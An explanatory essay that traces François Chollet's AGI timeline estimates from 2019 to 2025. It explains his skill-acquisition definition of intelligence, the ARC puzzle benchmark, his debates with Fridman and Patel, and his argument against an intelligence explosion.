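# How François Chollet's AGI timeline estimate changed, 2019 to 2025

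## What Chollet means by AGI and how his ARC test measures it

In August 2025 François Chollet said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about five years, down from his previous estimate of about ten. This was a large revision for someone who had long argued that bigger deep-learning systems would not by themselves produce AGI. In June 2024 he had called large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, an off-ramp on the path to AGI.

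Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, in 2015. He was working at Google in 2019 when he published the paper and the puzzle test that his later estimates are based on. On his website, he now describes himself as co-founder of Ndea, an AI company, and of ARC Prize, which runs a yearly contest around the test.

Chollet expects that within about five years a machine will pick up new skills about as efficiently as a human, over a similar range of problems. Many people who give dates for AGI mean something else, often a machine that can already do most of the work people do.

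### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) traced two ideas of machine intelligence through the history of AI, using definitions from two of the field's founders. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as getting machines to perform tasks that would require intelligence in a human. John McCarthy wanted machines that could do tasks that were new to them and that nobody had prepared them for. Chollet sides with McCarthy and thinks most researchers have in practice measured progress Minsky's way.

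Chess is Chollet's main example of why a machine's skill at a task does not prove general intelligence. In the 1970s the psychologist Allen Newell hoped that a machine would need planning, perception and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because human players use all of these. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without them, and researchers learned little about human thought from its success. People have to learn chess, so playing it well is good evidence that a person has a general ability to learn. It is not good evidence for a machine, because the builders may have supplied the skill without giving the machine that ability.

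Chollet names two such routes. Programmers can write the knowledge in by hand, or they can feed the system more training data. With enough data, even a crude program can play a video game very well by storing millions of game situations, each with a good move attached, and looking up the nearest match. He also points to OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

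Chollet grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. Local generalisation means handling new instances of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a whole domain, and his example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks in new domains. In 2019 he said that only humans, and possibly some other animals, could do this.

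### The definition as a formula

In words, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks depart from that practice. The 2019 paper turns this into mathematics by measuring information as program length. Write $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $H(s|t)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when it has $t$ to work from. If $t$ already holds most of what $s$ requires, $H(s|t)$ is small. Without some of its superscripts, the formula for the intelligence of a system $IS$ reads:

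$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

The terms are as follows.

- The scope is the set of tasks $T$ over which the average runs. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people, since human ability is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, for instance, and bad at finding the longest.
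- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, one possible sequence of examples and feedback, and $P_C$ is its probability. Only curricula that end in success enter the sum, so a system that succeeds some of the time earns only part of the credit.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples, add everything the system contained at the start, and ask what share of the true solution is still missing: $H(Sol\,|\,TrainSol, IS_0)/H(Sol)$.
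- $P_{IS,T}$ stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system before training: $(H(Sol) - H(Sol\,|\,IS_0))/H(Sol)$.
- $E$ is experience, the relevant and new information that reaches the system during training, added up step by step and divided by $H(Sol)$. If a fast learner has the answer after ten examples, the next ninety cost it nothing. For a slow learner that needs all hundred, all hundred count.

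Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of these, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on a third point at −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The shortest program that fits past data can leave out information needed for future cases, and generalisation difficulty measures how much.

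An example with invented numbers shows how the fraction works. Two systems both solve a puzzle whose shortest solution program is 100 bits long. System A starts with elementary knowledge of objects and counting, worth 40 of those bits, and gets 40 more from three demonstrations. It has to generalise to cover the remaining 20. Its priors are 0.4, its experience 0.4 and the generalisation difficulty 0.2, so with skill, value and probability all set to 1 it scores 0.2/(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.25. System B has trained on a million similar generated puzzles and starts with 90 of the bits. The same three demonstrations add 8, which leaves 2, so B scores 0.02/(0.9 + 0.08), or about 0.02. The two would tie on a leaderboard, but by Chollet's measure A is roughly twelve times as intelligent on this task, because B's training increased the denominator and removed most of the generalisation difficulty from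 the numerator. Counting the million puzzles as experience instead of priors would not help B, since the formula adds the two together.

In his conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet drew the same contrast between a language model trained on millions of generated puzzles and a five-year-old who has never taken an IQ test.

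Nobody can compute the formula for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Chollet presented it as a guide for designing tests and acknowledged that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a friendly critique, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems fair, since Chollet meant the definition to be useful more than complete.

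The formula also has no term for computing power. The paper mentions efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions but leaves them out. A program that saw only three demonstrations and tried billions of candidate answers could therefore score very well. Chollet has since given computational efficiency much more weight. In the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he treats brute force with enormous computing power as a shortcut around intelligence. The difference matters in practice because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

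### An ARC task, step by step

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, together with the definition. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its harder successors of 2025 and 2026. The test is designed to limit prior knowledge and practice to a level that people and machines share. Its score is based on how many unfamiliar tasks the test-taker solves, not on calculating the formula.

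Each task consists of a few demonstrations, usually about three, and one or more tests. A demonstration is a pair of grids, an input and its correct output. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people normally see as colours. A test supplies only an input. The test-taker has to build the whole output grid, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell means failure. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts, but *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives the current number as two. According to the same paper, the 1,000 tasks consist of 400 easier public ones for training, 400 harder public ones for evaluation, and two sets of 100 that the organisers withhold so that developers cannot prepare for them.

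The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four. It includes small numbers, simple geometry such as symmetry and containment, and the ideas that objects hold together, that they persist when covered, and that some things move towards goals. The tasks contain no words, real-world pictures or learned symbols such as arrows.

Here is a small invented task of this kind, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

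```
Demonstration 1          Demonstration 2          Test
0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0      2 0 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 4 4 4
0 3 3 0     0 5 5 0      0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 3 0 0  →  0 5 0 0      0 0 8 8  →  0 0 2 2      0 0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0 5     0 0 0 0      0 0 8 8     0 0 2 2      6 0 0 0
```

The file contains only digits, but a solver first sees objects: each input has one larger shape and one single cell. In the output, the grid is the same size, the single cell is gone, and the larger shape is in the same place but has a different colour. The rule that fits both demonstrations is to repaint the larger shape in the single cell's colour and then erase the cell. The first demonstration alone would also fit "turn every 3 into a 5" or "use the colour found in the bottom right corner", but the second contains no 3s or 5s, and its single cell is at the top left. In the test, the rule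 turns the row of 4s into a row of 6s and erases the 6 at the bottom left.

### How well people do

Chollet's figures for human performance have varied. In 2019 he reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. In June 2024 he told Patel that average people scored about 85%, that any smart adult should reach 90 to 95%, and that a five-year-old could score more than 50%. In his textbook he tells readers they would easily score above 95%, and The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports the same figure from a talk he gave in 2025. On the original private tasks, Chollet and colleagues cite two testers who scored 97% and 98%.

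A much larger study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), found lower scores. It recruited 1,729 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave most of them five tasks each and allowed three attempts per task. Participants averaged 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the harder public evaluation tasks. With two attempts, as under the current rules, the evaluation average falls to 60.2%. A quarter of the evaluation group did not finish, and the three-attempt evaluation average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9% depending on how they are counted. An earlier estimate of 83.8%, probably the source of Chollet's "about 85", came from only 40 of the training tasks.

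LeGris and colleagues also found that 790 of the 800 public tasks were each solved by at least one participant, although only ten or twelve people tried each task. So Chollet is right that almost every task can be solved by someone with no special training. This does not mean that a typical person can solve almost all of them, and ARC Prize's 2024 target of 85% is well above the average online worker's score on the evaluation tasks.

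Chollet listed other weaknesses himself in 2019. He had not measured the generalisation difficulty of the tasks or shown that a good score predicts success at anything else. With only 1,000 tasks, there might be some unintelligent shortcut for solving them. His larger claim, that a machine which solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, was in his words "highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect". Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of text before they answer, have since come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems.

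### Two ways for a machine to learn

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, engineers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and it predicts each next piece of text. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model answers every later question with the same formula. Pre-training scaling means doing this with more data, parameters and computing power.

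Chollet describes a model built this way as a kind of database. Pre-training leaves it with millions of small, reusable text-processing programs, and a prompt retrieves one of them or a blend of several. This works as long as the new problem resembles something in the training text. Each ARC task follows its own logic, so in principle the model has no ready-made program to retrieve.

In program search, also called program synthesis, the programmer writes a small language of basic operations, and the computer combines them until some combination turns every demonstration input into its output. For the invented task above, a program might find the objects, pick the smallest, read its colour, erase it, pick the largest and repaint it. Two demonstrations are enough to reject nearly every wrong candidate. The difficulty is that the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length,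 a problem computer scientists call combinatorial explosion. With 50 basic operations, there are about 15.6 billion possible six-step programs and about 781 billion seven-step programs.

Gradient descent and program search have nearly opposite strengths. In gradient descent, the error shows at every step how to adjust the parameters, so the search takes little compute for its size, but it needs a dense supply of examples and the result is reliable only near them. Program search can find a general rule from one or two examples, but a failed candidate usually provides little information about what to try next. In the first public ARC contest, in 2020, the winning entry used only brute-force program search and scored 20%, while no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Chollet and colleagues estimated that one of the better methods of 2024, in which a language model writes and corrects the candidate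 programs, would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%.

Since 2019, Chollet has preferred to combine search with a neural network that proposes which branches look promising. He compares this to a chess player who uses intuition to pick out a few moves and then calculates only those.

Chollet uses the broader term "test-time adaptation" for any method in which a model changes or searches while it works on a new task. In test-time training, the software makes variations of the task's demonstrations and briefly trains the model on them by gradient descent before it answers, so each task gets a slightly different model. Other methods search through candidate programs or through chains of reasoning in ordinary language. Chollet and colleagues reported in January 2025 that, among systems that predict the output grid directly, none with a frozen model had scored above 11%, while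 the best with test-time training had passed 50%.

### Why his date is not a date for automation

Chollet distinguishes automation from intelligence. He told Patel that memorised skill can automate almost anything as long as the work does not change, and he granted that this might cover many jobs. Patel described a hypothetical company that records everything its remote workers do on screen, trains a model on the recordings and replaces the staff. If that succeeded, many forecasters would say AGI had arrived. Chollet would say the company had used data to produce skill rather than intelligence. Most jobs could therefore be automated years before AGI in his sense arrives.

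Widespread use of AI in the economy could come years after a system meets Chollet's definition of AGI. A system able to learn new trades as quickly as a human apprentice would meet the definition before it had learned any, and employers would still have to train it, pay for it and trust it. The definition doesn't cover wages, robots or how quickly companies adopt new tools. Chollet expects such a system to be useful across most of what people do, so in his view the interval might be short, but that expectation rests on a link between ARC and real work that he called speculative.

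*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's, if interpreted through ARC, can be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. A system may outdo an educated adult on tasks that depend on knowledge and still do very badly on unfamiliar reasoning tasks, in which case it could qualify as AGI under a performance-based definition but not under Chollet's.

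An AGI timeline also needs a fixed threshold. In 2019 Chollet called general intelligence a spectrum and rejected AGI in any absolute sense, so an AGI date in his sense has to mean the year when machines learn roughly as efficiently as people do. Someone who expects most jobs to be automated only in the 2040s may still agree with him about when that will happen.

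## 2016 to January 2024: scaling will pay off but will not lead to AGI

Between 2016 and January 2024, Chollet said a lot about how researchers would have to build general intelligence but very little about when they would succeed. He expected deep-learning systems to keep improving as they grew and to become commercially useful, but he did not think size alone would enable them to handle unfamiliar problems.

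### From logic experiments to the 2017 textbook

By Chollet's account, he was training recurrent neural networks in early 2016 to classify statements in first-order logic. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. First-order logic is a formal language for sentences built from words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". He found that his networks learned which keywords went with which answers instead of learning the logic.

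A simple example (not Chollet's) shows the difference. For whole numbers, "every number has some number larger than it" is true, and "some number is larger than every number" is false. In logical notation, these statements are $\forall x\,\exists y\,(y > x)$ and $\exists y\,\forall x\,(y > x)$. They contain the same symbols in a different order, so a network that only matches keywords cannot tell which is true.

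Keyword matching can still be useful. In 2016, Chollet and five colleagues wrote *DeepMath*, a paper on premise selection, which means picking, from a large library of proved theorems, the few likely to help prove a new one. Proving a theorem about prime numbers often requires other theorems about prime numbers, so a network can do well at this task without following an argument. Chollet's networks were also tiny by later standards, so their failure doesn't show that larger ones would fail in the same way. To show that, he needed a general argument about how such networks learn.

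Chollet published two essays in July 2017 that also form part of his textbook. He summarized the first as arguing that deep-learning models adapt only to situations very close to past data, which left them "very far from human-level AI". In the second, he predicted that engineers would combine deep learning, for intuition and pattern recognition, with formal program-like modules, for reasoning and abstraction. Discrete search would find and assemble those modules with little or no human involvement.

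Chollet explained the reasoning most fully in September 2019, in the first of two Lex Fridman Podcast episodes titled *François Chollet*. To sort lists, for instance, a neural network has to learn from examples what the sorted version of each kind of list looks like, and it becomes unreliable on lists unlike those examples. A programmer can write a procedure that sorts any list in a few lines of code, perhaps just two nested loops.

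In the same conversation, Chollet said there was no hard limit to what a deep network could learn, as long as it was flexible enough and had examples covering the whole range of situations. Depending on the problem, that could mean ten thousand examples or trillions. His objection was about cost and efficiency, which is consistent with his denial in 2025 that he had ever predicted a wall. On this view, scaling could still bring a great deal of progress wherever companies can afford the data.

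Fridman asked Chollet about AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is that over 70 years of AI research, the most successful methods were general ones that made use of growing computing power. Chollet agreed about the past 70 years but doubted that the next 70 would be the same. He argued that once computing power is plentiful, data becomes the scarce resource, and researchers will have to turn to methods that learn more from less data.

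Program synthesis, the alternative Chollet favoured, was barely working. Asked how far it had come, he first compared it to deep learning in the 1990s, then called that too optimistic. By the 1990s researchers already had backpropagation, the procedure that makes training deep networks practical, and he thought nobody had yet found the equivalent for program synthesis. The only real-world application he knew of was Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that works out from a few examples how to reformat a column of cells.

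### The argument against an intelligence explosion

Some AI forecasts depend on an intelligence explosion, in which a machine becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design, the improved machine makes a still better one, and machine intelligence soon far exceeds the human level. Chollet argued against this idea in a November 2017 essay originally titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". His website now lists the essay with "implausibility" in place of "impossibility".

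The first of the essay's two main arguments is that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck. Chollet gave Fridman the example of Einstein, who might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time. Many people alive today may be as clever but have achieved little. Much of what people can do is also stored outside their heads, in books, computers and institutions. Improving one brain would therefore achieve less than enthusiasts expect.

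The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superhuman AI, answered nine days later with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It points out that human intelligence, however specialised, is general enough for people to have walked on the Moon, which no octopus has done. This is a strong objection. A chimpanzee raised in a human household never learns to read, even with books and teachers within reach, so the brain is sometimes the bottleneck. Chollet's examples compare people with other people, whose brains differ very little, so they are weak evidence about a machine that differs from people as much as people differ from chimpanzees.

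His other argument, which is more relevant to timelines, is about bottlenecks. Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves and gives science as an example. Science produces technologies, such as computers and the internet, that speed up science. If self-improvement led to explosions, scientific progress should be exploding. Chollet had already argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that it was not. The numbers of researchers and computers had grown exponentially, he wrote, but physicists did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940.

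On the Lex Fridman Podcast he supported this with work by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from roughly the past 150 years. By Chollet's account, the rate of significant discovery was flat in physics, biology and medicine. He attributed this to discoveries getting harder, because the first people in a field make the easy ones and later researchers must absorb more knowledge, coordinate with more colleagues and pay for more expensive experiments. He compared a self-improving system to a device that uses its own acceleration to accelerate further. Air resistance limits its speed, and if engineers remove the air, another limit takes over, ultimately the speed of light.

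The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a related case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, while exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

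However, whether progress is linear depends on the unit of measurement. In chess, each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a machine whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. Expert ratings of scientific discoveries have a similar weakness, since nobody knows what it would mean for one discovery to be twice as significant as another.

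### What the argument implies about speed

Invented numbers can illustrate Chollet's model of progress. Suppose the resources going into a field double every ten years, and each discovery of a given size requires twice the resources of the one before. The field then makes one such discovery every decade, so its progress is linear even though its resources grow exponentially. Now suppose AI systems join the research and resources start to double every two years. The field then makes a discovery every two years, five times as fast as before, but its progress is still linear.

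For the line to curve upwards, each discovery would also have to shorten the doubling time. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect this because better AI would do more of the research that improves AI. Chollet expects some other part of the system, such as data, experiments or coordination, to hold the process back before an explosion happens. He told Fridman that this was his intuition and that he was not trying to prove anything.

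Chollet's argument, if correct, counts against forecasts in which AGI arrives suddenly because a weaker system redesigns itself, and against the idea that superhuman intelligence must follow within weeks of human-level intelligence. It doesn't give a date for AGI. A field that advances linearly can still reach AGI, and the date depends on how much work remains and how fast resources grow, which the argument doesn't address. Chollet could therefore later halve his estimate of the time to AGI without retracting anything he had said about intelligence explosions.

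### No date in 2019

In September 2019, Fridman asked him about timing. Chollet said that deep learning had surprised him many times around 2013 and 2014, before researchers had worked out what it could and could not do. He then said, "I don't think we're very close to human level intelligence." He saw no reason why researchers would not get there eventually, but he gave no year.

Chollet mentioned specific time spans twice near the end of the conversation. He first described a founder who tells investors that deep learning works like the brain, that it can solve self-driving and robotics, and that AI will arrive "within 15 years or even 10 years". He said none of this was true. A few minutes later, he said that people who invest in the dream of AGI would wait perhaps 10 or 15 years and nothing would happen.

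Taken literally, these remarks rule out AGI before about 2029 or 2034, and his August 2025 estimate of about five years falls between those dates. But he was complaining about salesmanship, and the first remark rejects several claims at once. The remarks show that he thought ten years was too soon, but not whether he had 20 years in mind or 80. He also called program synthesis a future cornerstone of AI research "in the next century", which suggests that he was thinking on a long timescale.

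Chollet was willing to give dates for narrower questions. In PyImageSearch's *An interview with François Chollet* (2018), he complained that the industry oversold its technology, and he correctly predicted that radiologists would "definitely still have a job in five years". That was a forecast about automation, which he treats separately from intelligence.

In 2019, then, Chollet had a view on how AGI would be reached but gave no estimate of when. He thought that deep learning alone would not produce it, that program search would have to be part of the answer, and that program search was in its infancy. He later gave ten years as his previous estimate, but that figure does not appear in this interview or in the one that followed in 2020.

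### The first ARC contest and GPT-3

In the 2020 ARC contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, brute-force program search scored 20% and deep learning scored almost nothing. This result was the best experimental evidence Chollet had at the time, and it agreed with what he had been saying since 2017.

He discussed the result later that year in his second Lex Fridman Podcast episode. Machine scores had started at zero and begun to rise within two weeks, which he took as a sign that the test was hard but not hopeless. He had also used the contest to check whether anyone could find a trick that solved the tasks without real reasoning, and nobody had. He acknowledged as a flaw that entrants were partly guessing what kinds of task the hidden set would contain and preparing for those.

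That admission weakens the result as support for his own approach. A human programmer chose and wrote the winning program's basic operations, and by Chollet's definition the intelligence in such a program belongs largely to its programmer. Chollet and colleagues later reported that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, so brute force could solve about half the test. The contest showed that the deep-learning methods of 2020 could not do these puzzles, but it was much weaker evidence that program search was leading towards general intelligence.

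In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI said it could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Chollet said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this would be novel and very interesting if true, but that he was not convinced. He thought it more likely that the model recognised each task from something similar in its training text. He expected larger GPT models to write more plausible text but to keep making false and contradictory statements, because plausibility was the only constraint on what they wrote. He did not think more layers and more data would fix this.

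Fridman asked whether a model with 100 trillion parameters would change Chollet's mind. Chollet said no, and predicted that developers would run short of data before computing power. He said OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on much of the web, and nobody would be able to use a hundred times more. He was wrong about the amount, since GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, about 120 times as many. Developers could therefore scale models further than he believed in 2020, which matters for his later estimates.

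Chollet also told Fridman that even a model trained on everything people had ever recorded would face a future that differed from its training data. He gave the example of an average person who learned to drive in Silicon Valley and can immediately drive a rental car in Tokyo, where traffic keeps to the other side, the signs are different and the roads are narrower. He said Google researchers had found about 30 million road situations completely insufficient for training a driving model, while a person needs 20 or 30 hours of practice. Difficult problems, in his words, require "some amount of test time adaptation", but GPT-3's parameters stayed fixed while it answered.

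Chollet again gave no year for AGI in this conversation, but he named human-level performance on ARC as a milestone. He said it "will take a while" and that by the time machines reached it, they would probably be close to human level in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve a problem unlike any met before. People might not recognise such systems as AGI, because they need not behave like humans. This tied his expectations to a score that anyone could follow. If performance on ARC rose quickly, he would be under pressure to expect AGI sooner or explain why the test had been too easy.

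### "A pipe dream" and a distinction

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and by January 2023 many people in technology expected generative AI to transform society within a few years. Chollet responded with a Twitter thread describing an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, generative AI would become a common way of using most technology products, and models only slightly better than those of the day would become people's interface to the world's information. In the pessimistic case, language models would succeed only in niches such as marketing and copywriting, and would prove to be a bubble.

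He thought the evidence so far favoured the pessimistic case. But he expected language models to improve tremendously over the next few years in both quality and cost, so he thought the outcome would fall somewhere between that case and the optimistic one. He added in passing that even the optimistic case had nothing to do with AGI, which "is a pipe dream".

Chollet probably did not mean that nobody will ever build AGI, although the phrase sounds that way on its own. He had told Fridman in 2019 that he saw no reason why researchers would not reach human-level intelligence, and he had spent years designing a test to help them do it.

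In a January 2024 thread, Chollet distinguished AGI in the popular sense from the general AI he wants to build. He had long disliked the popular term. In his 2017 essay he denied that general intelligence exists, because every mind is specialised for some range of problems. In 2019 he said he was never quite sure whether people who talked about AGI meant something much smarter than humans or something humanlike, and he mocked the notion that a machine becomes infinitely valuable once it passes some IQ threshold. If he meant AGI in the popular sense when he called it a "pipe dream", that would be consistent with his working towards a machine that learns new skills as efficiently as a person.

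The second thread therefore softens the first considerably on whether general AI is possible, but hardly at all on how or when researchers might build it. Chollet did not say that language models were getting closer to the general AI he wanted, and he gave no year for it. He had not made the distinction in January 2023, so readers of that thread could reasonably have taken him to mean "never". Given that distinction, his later estimate of about five years does not reverse the "pipe dream" remark, because it refers to the kind of general AI he had always considered possible.

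## Spring and summer 2024: large language models as an off-ramp

In May 2024 Chollet wrote in a post that, if progress stayed as slow as it had been, AI would not learn as efficiently as people do for at least the next five years. Learning that efficiently is close to what he means by AGI, so the post amounts to a forecast of no AGI before about May 2029 unless progress speeds up. It gives no latest date for AGI.

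Progress on ARC had been slow. The best score on the hidden tasks rose from 20% in 2020 to about 33% in early 2024, a little over three points a year. At that pace, the best score would reach about 50% in 2029 and ARC Prize's target of 85% around 2040. This projection is only an illustration, not Chollet's own calculation, and test scores rarely rise in straight lines.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize with more than $1 million in prize money. The first team to score 85% would win $500,000, as long as it published its solution. Chollet explained his thinking that month in two long interviews, one with Patel and one with the physicist Sean Carroll, in the Mindscape podcast episode *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*. Carroll told Chollet he was "100% on your side", so the Patel interview is the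 better record of how Chollet answered objections.

### Fetching a program and writing one

Chollet called large language models "interpolative memory". To interpolate is to estimate what lies between known points. In his account, training fits a huge smooth surface to the training text, and the model answers a question by finding the matching place on that surface, even if no training example sits exactly there. He told Carroll that this is why a model trained on both Shakespeare and pirates can blend the two and write like a Shakespearean pirate. He said the surface becomes unreliable far from anything in the training text.

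Believers in scaling pointed to scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it. Chollet accepted these relationships but questioned how researchers measured performance. He told Patel that the usual benchmarks, even those meant to test reasoning, tested memory, because a model could pass them by memorising a limited set of reasoning patterns.

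Patel tested this claim against GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which leading models scored about 95%. One problem is to find how many students in a class of 30 are not 11, 12 or 13 years old, given that a tenth are 11, a fifth are 12 and a third are 13. Chollet thought a model could solve this by recalling a template (work out the fractions, add them, subtract from the total) and putting in the new numbers. He did not mind if people called that reasoning, but he cared about the kind needed when no stored template fits and the solver has to build a new program from pieces of old ones, which he considered dramatically harder.

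He illustrated the difference with the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW, and a shift of 9 turns it into LJC. One short program can handle every shift by taking the number as input. According to Chollet, models could manage shifts of 3 or 5, which are common in examples on the internet, but failed at an arbitrary shift such as 9. He argued that the number would not matter if they had the general program. He gave no failure rates, but if he was right about the pattern, it is good evidence that those models had stored particular cases instead of the rule. It is weaker evidence that a model could never work out a rule it had not stored.

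Models could also fail because a question looked too familiar. Chollet told Carroll that early versions of ChatGPT, when asked whether one kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers was heavier, said the two weighed the same, which is the right answer to a much more common riddle. Developers had since fixed that error by training the models on the question. He thought this kind of fix worked for one type of question at a time, whereas a person who understood the mistake would also stop making it in other types of questions.

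Patel objected that Chollet was applying a double standard, because children also need years of drills to learn mathematics, and nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorised algebra. Chollet agreed with much of this, saying that school is mostly memorisation, that people who add two numbers are running a stored program, and that human thought is always a mixture of memory and reasoning. But he denied that people are limited to memory, since they can also cope with situations that neither their own experience nor evolution has prepared them for.

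### The grammar book and the spectrum

Patel's better counterexample was Google's Gemini 1.5. Researchers gave the model a dictionary and a grammar book for a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in its training data, and the model could then translate into it. Patel took this as a sign that pre-training on more data makes a model better at learning new things.

Chollet first replied that a model with such an ability would do well on ARC, where the puzzles are much simpler. When asked again, he said he assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its training data. He gave Carroll a more general version of this answer. When a model performs a new task by using information in its prompt, researchers call it "in-context learning." Chollet said it wasn't learning, because the model was still fetching a set of rules, even if it wasn't fetching an answer.

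This is plausible up to a point, since translating with a dictionary and a grammar is a familiar activity even when the language is new. But it implies that a template can be useful in new situations, including translating a language the model has never seen. If a template can be that general, it is hard to say how using one differs from learning. Chollet needed a test that models couldn't pass by fetching templates, and he relied on ARC for that.

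Patel also pointed out that people see ARC tasks as coloured grids, while a language model normally receives them as long strings of digits, which a person would struggle with too. Chollet thought the grids were small enough that this did not matter. He argued that a language model trained on some ARC tasks could easily solve slight variations of them, so it could evidently read the input. He attributed the models' poor scores solely to the tasks being unfamiliar.

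Patel's broadest objection was that generality comes in degrees. People's scores vary widely on tests that resemble ARC, although all people have general intelligence. The models of the day had fewer than a trillion parameters, compared with roughly 10 to 30 trillion connections in a human brain, so perhaps they were low on the same scale and would become more general as they grew. He also mentioned grokking, in which a small network first memorises the answers to a set of sums and then, after much more training, learns the rule that produces them.

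Chollet partly agreed. When Patel said that language models covered the earliest part of the spectrum, he answered, "I think so." He also agreed that they generalise to some degree, because a model has a limited number of parameters and has to compress what it learns, and a compressed rule covers more cases than a list of answers. But he did not think that making the models bigger was moving them along the spectrum. GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors, he said, but "the same degree of generalization". In his view, a model was a smooth curve fitted to data, so it could generalise only to situations near that data, however large it was.

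That limit was a theoretical claim about a type of model. His evidence was that language models had grown enormously since 2020 while their scores on ARC had stayed very low. This fits his claim, but it would also fit if ARC was hard for the models for several reasons at once, including that they read grids poorly.

### How hard the missing part would be

Neither side in this debate thought that scaling pre-training was enough. Patel reported that friends of his who expected AGI within a couple of years also wanted to add System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate, to the fast intuition that models already had. They would have a model produce chains of reasoning and use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to favour the chains that ended in correct answers. They considered this fairly straightforward.

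Chollet considered System 2 the whole problem. "We have the memory. We don't have the intelligence yet," he said. He thought enlarging the memory was easy because it only took more data, while designing the architecture of System 2 was "the very hard and unobvious part". He called this his intuition and said that experiments would settle the question.

His expectations about timing depended more on this intuition than on his claims about memorisation. If pre-training provides most of what AGI needs and the rest is ordinary engineering, AGI could be close even though language models alone will never get there. But if the rest requires an invention nobody has made, we can infer very little about the date from the size of today's models. The first serious test of who was right was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced that December.

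### Cole's 35%

Jack Cole's system already adapted while it worked. It had reached about 35% on ARC, the best result at the time, with a language model of only 240 million parameters. Patel noted that the leading models were about a thousand times bigger and asked why ARC scores would not follow the pattern of other benchmarks, rising slowly for a while and then quickly reaching the top.

Chollet attributed the score to two steps. Cole first trained the model on millions of generated ARC-style puzzles, which Chollet regarded as an attempt to prepare for the test. Cole then added test-time training, so that the model adjusted to each task before answering. Chollet said this second step was "working extremely well" and that the score would fall to 1 or 2% without it.

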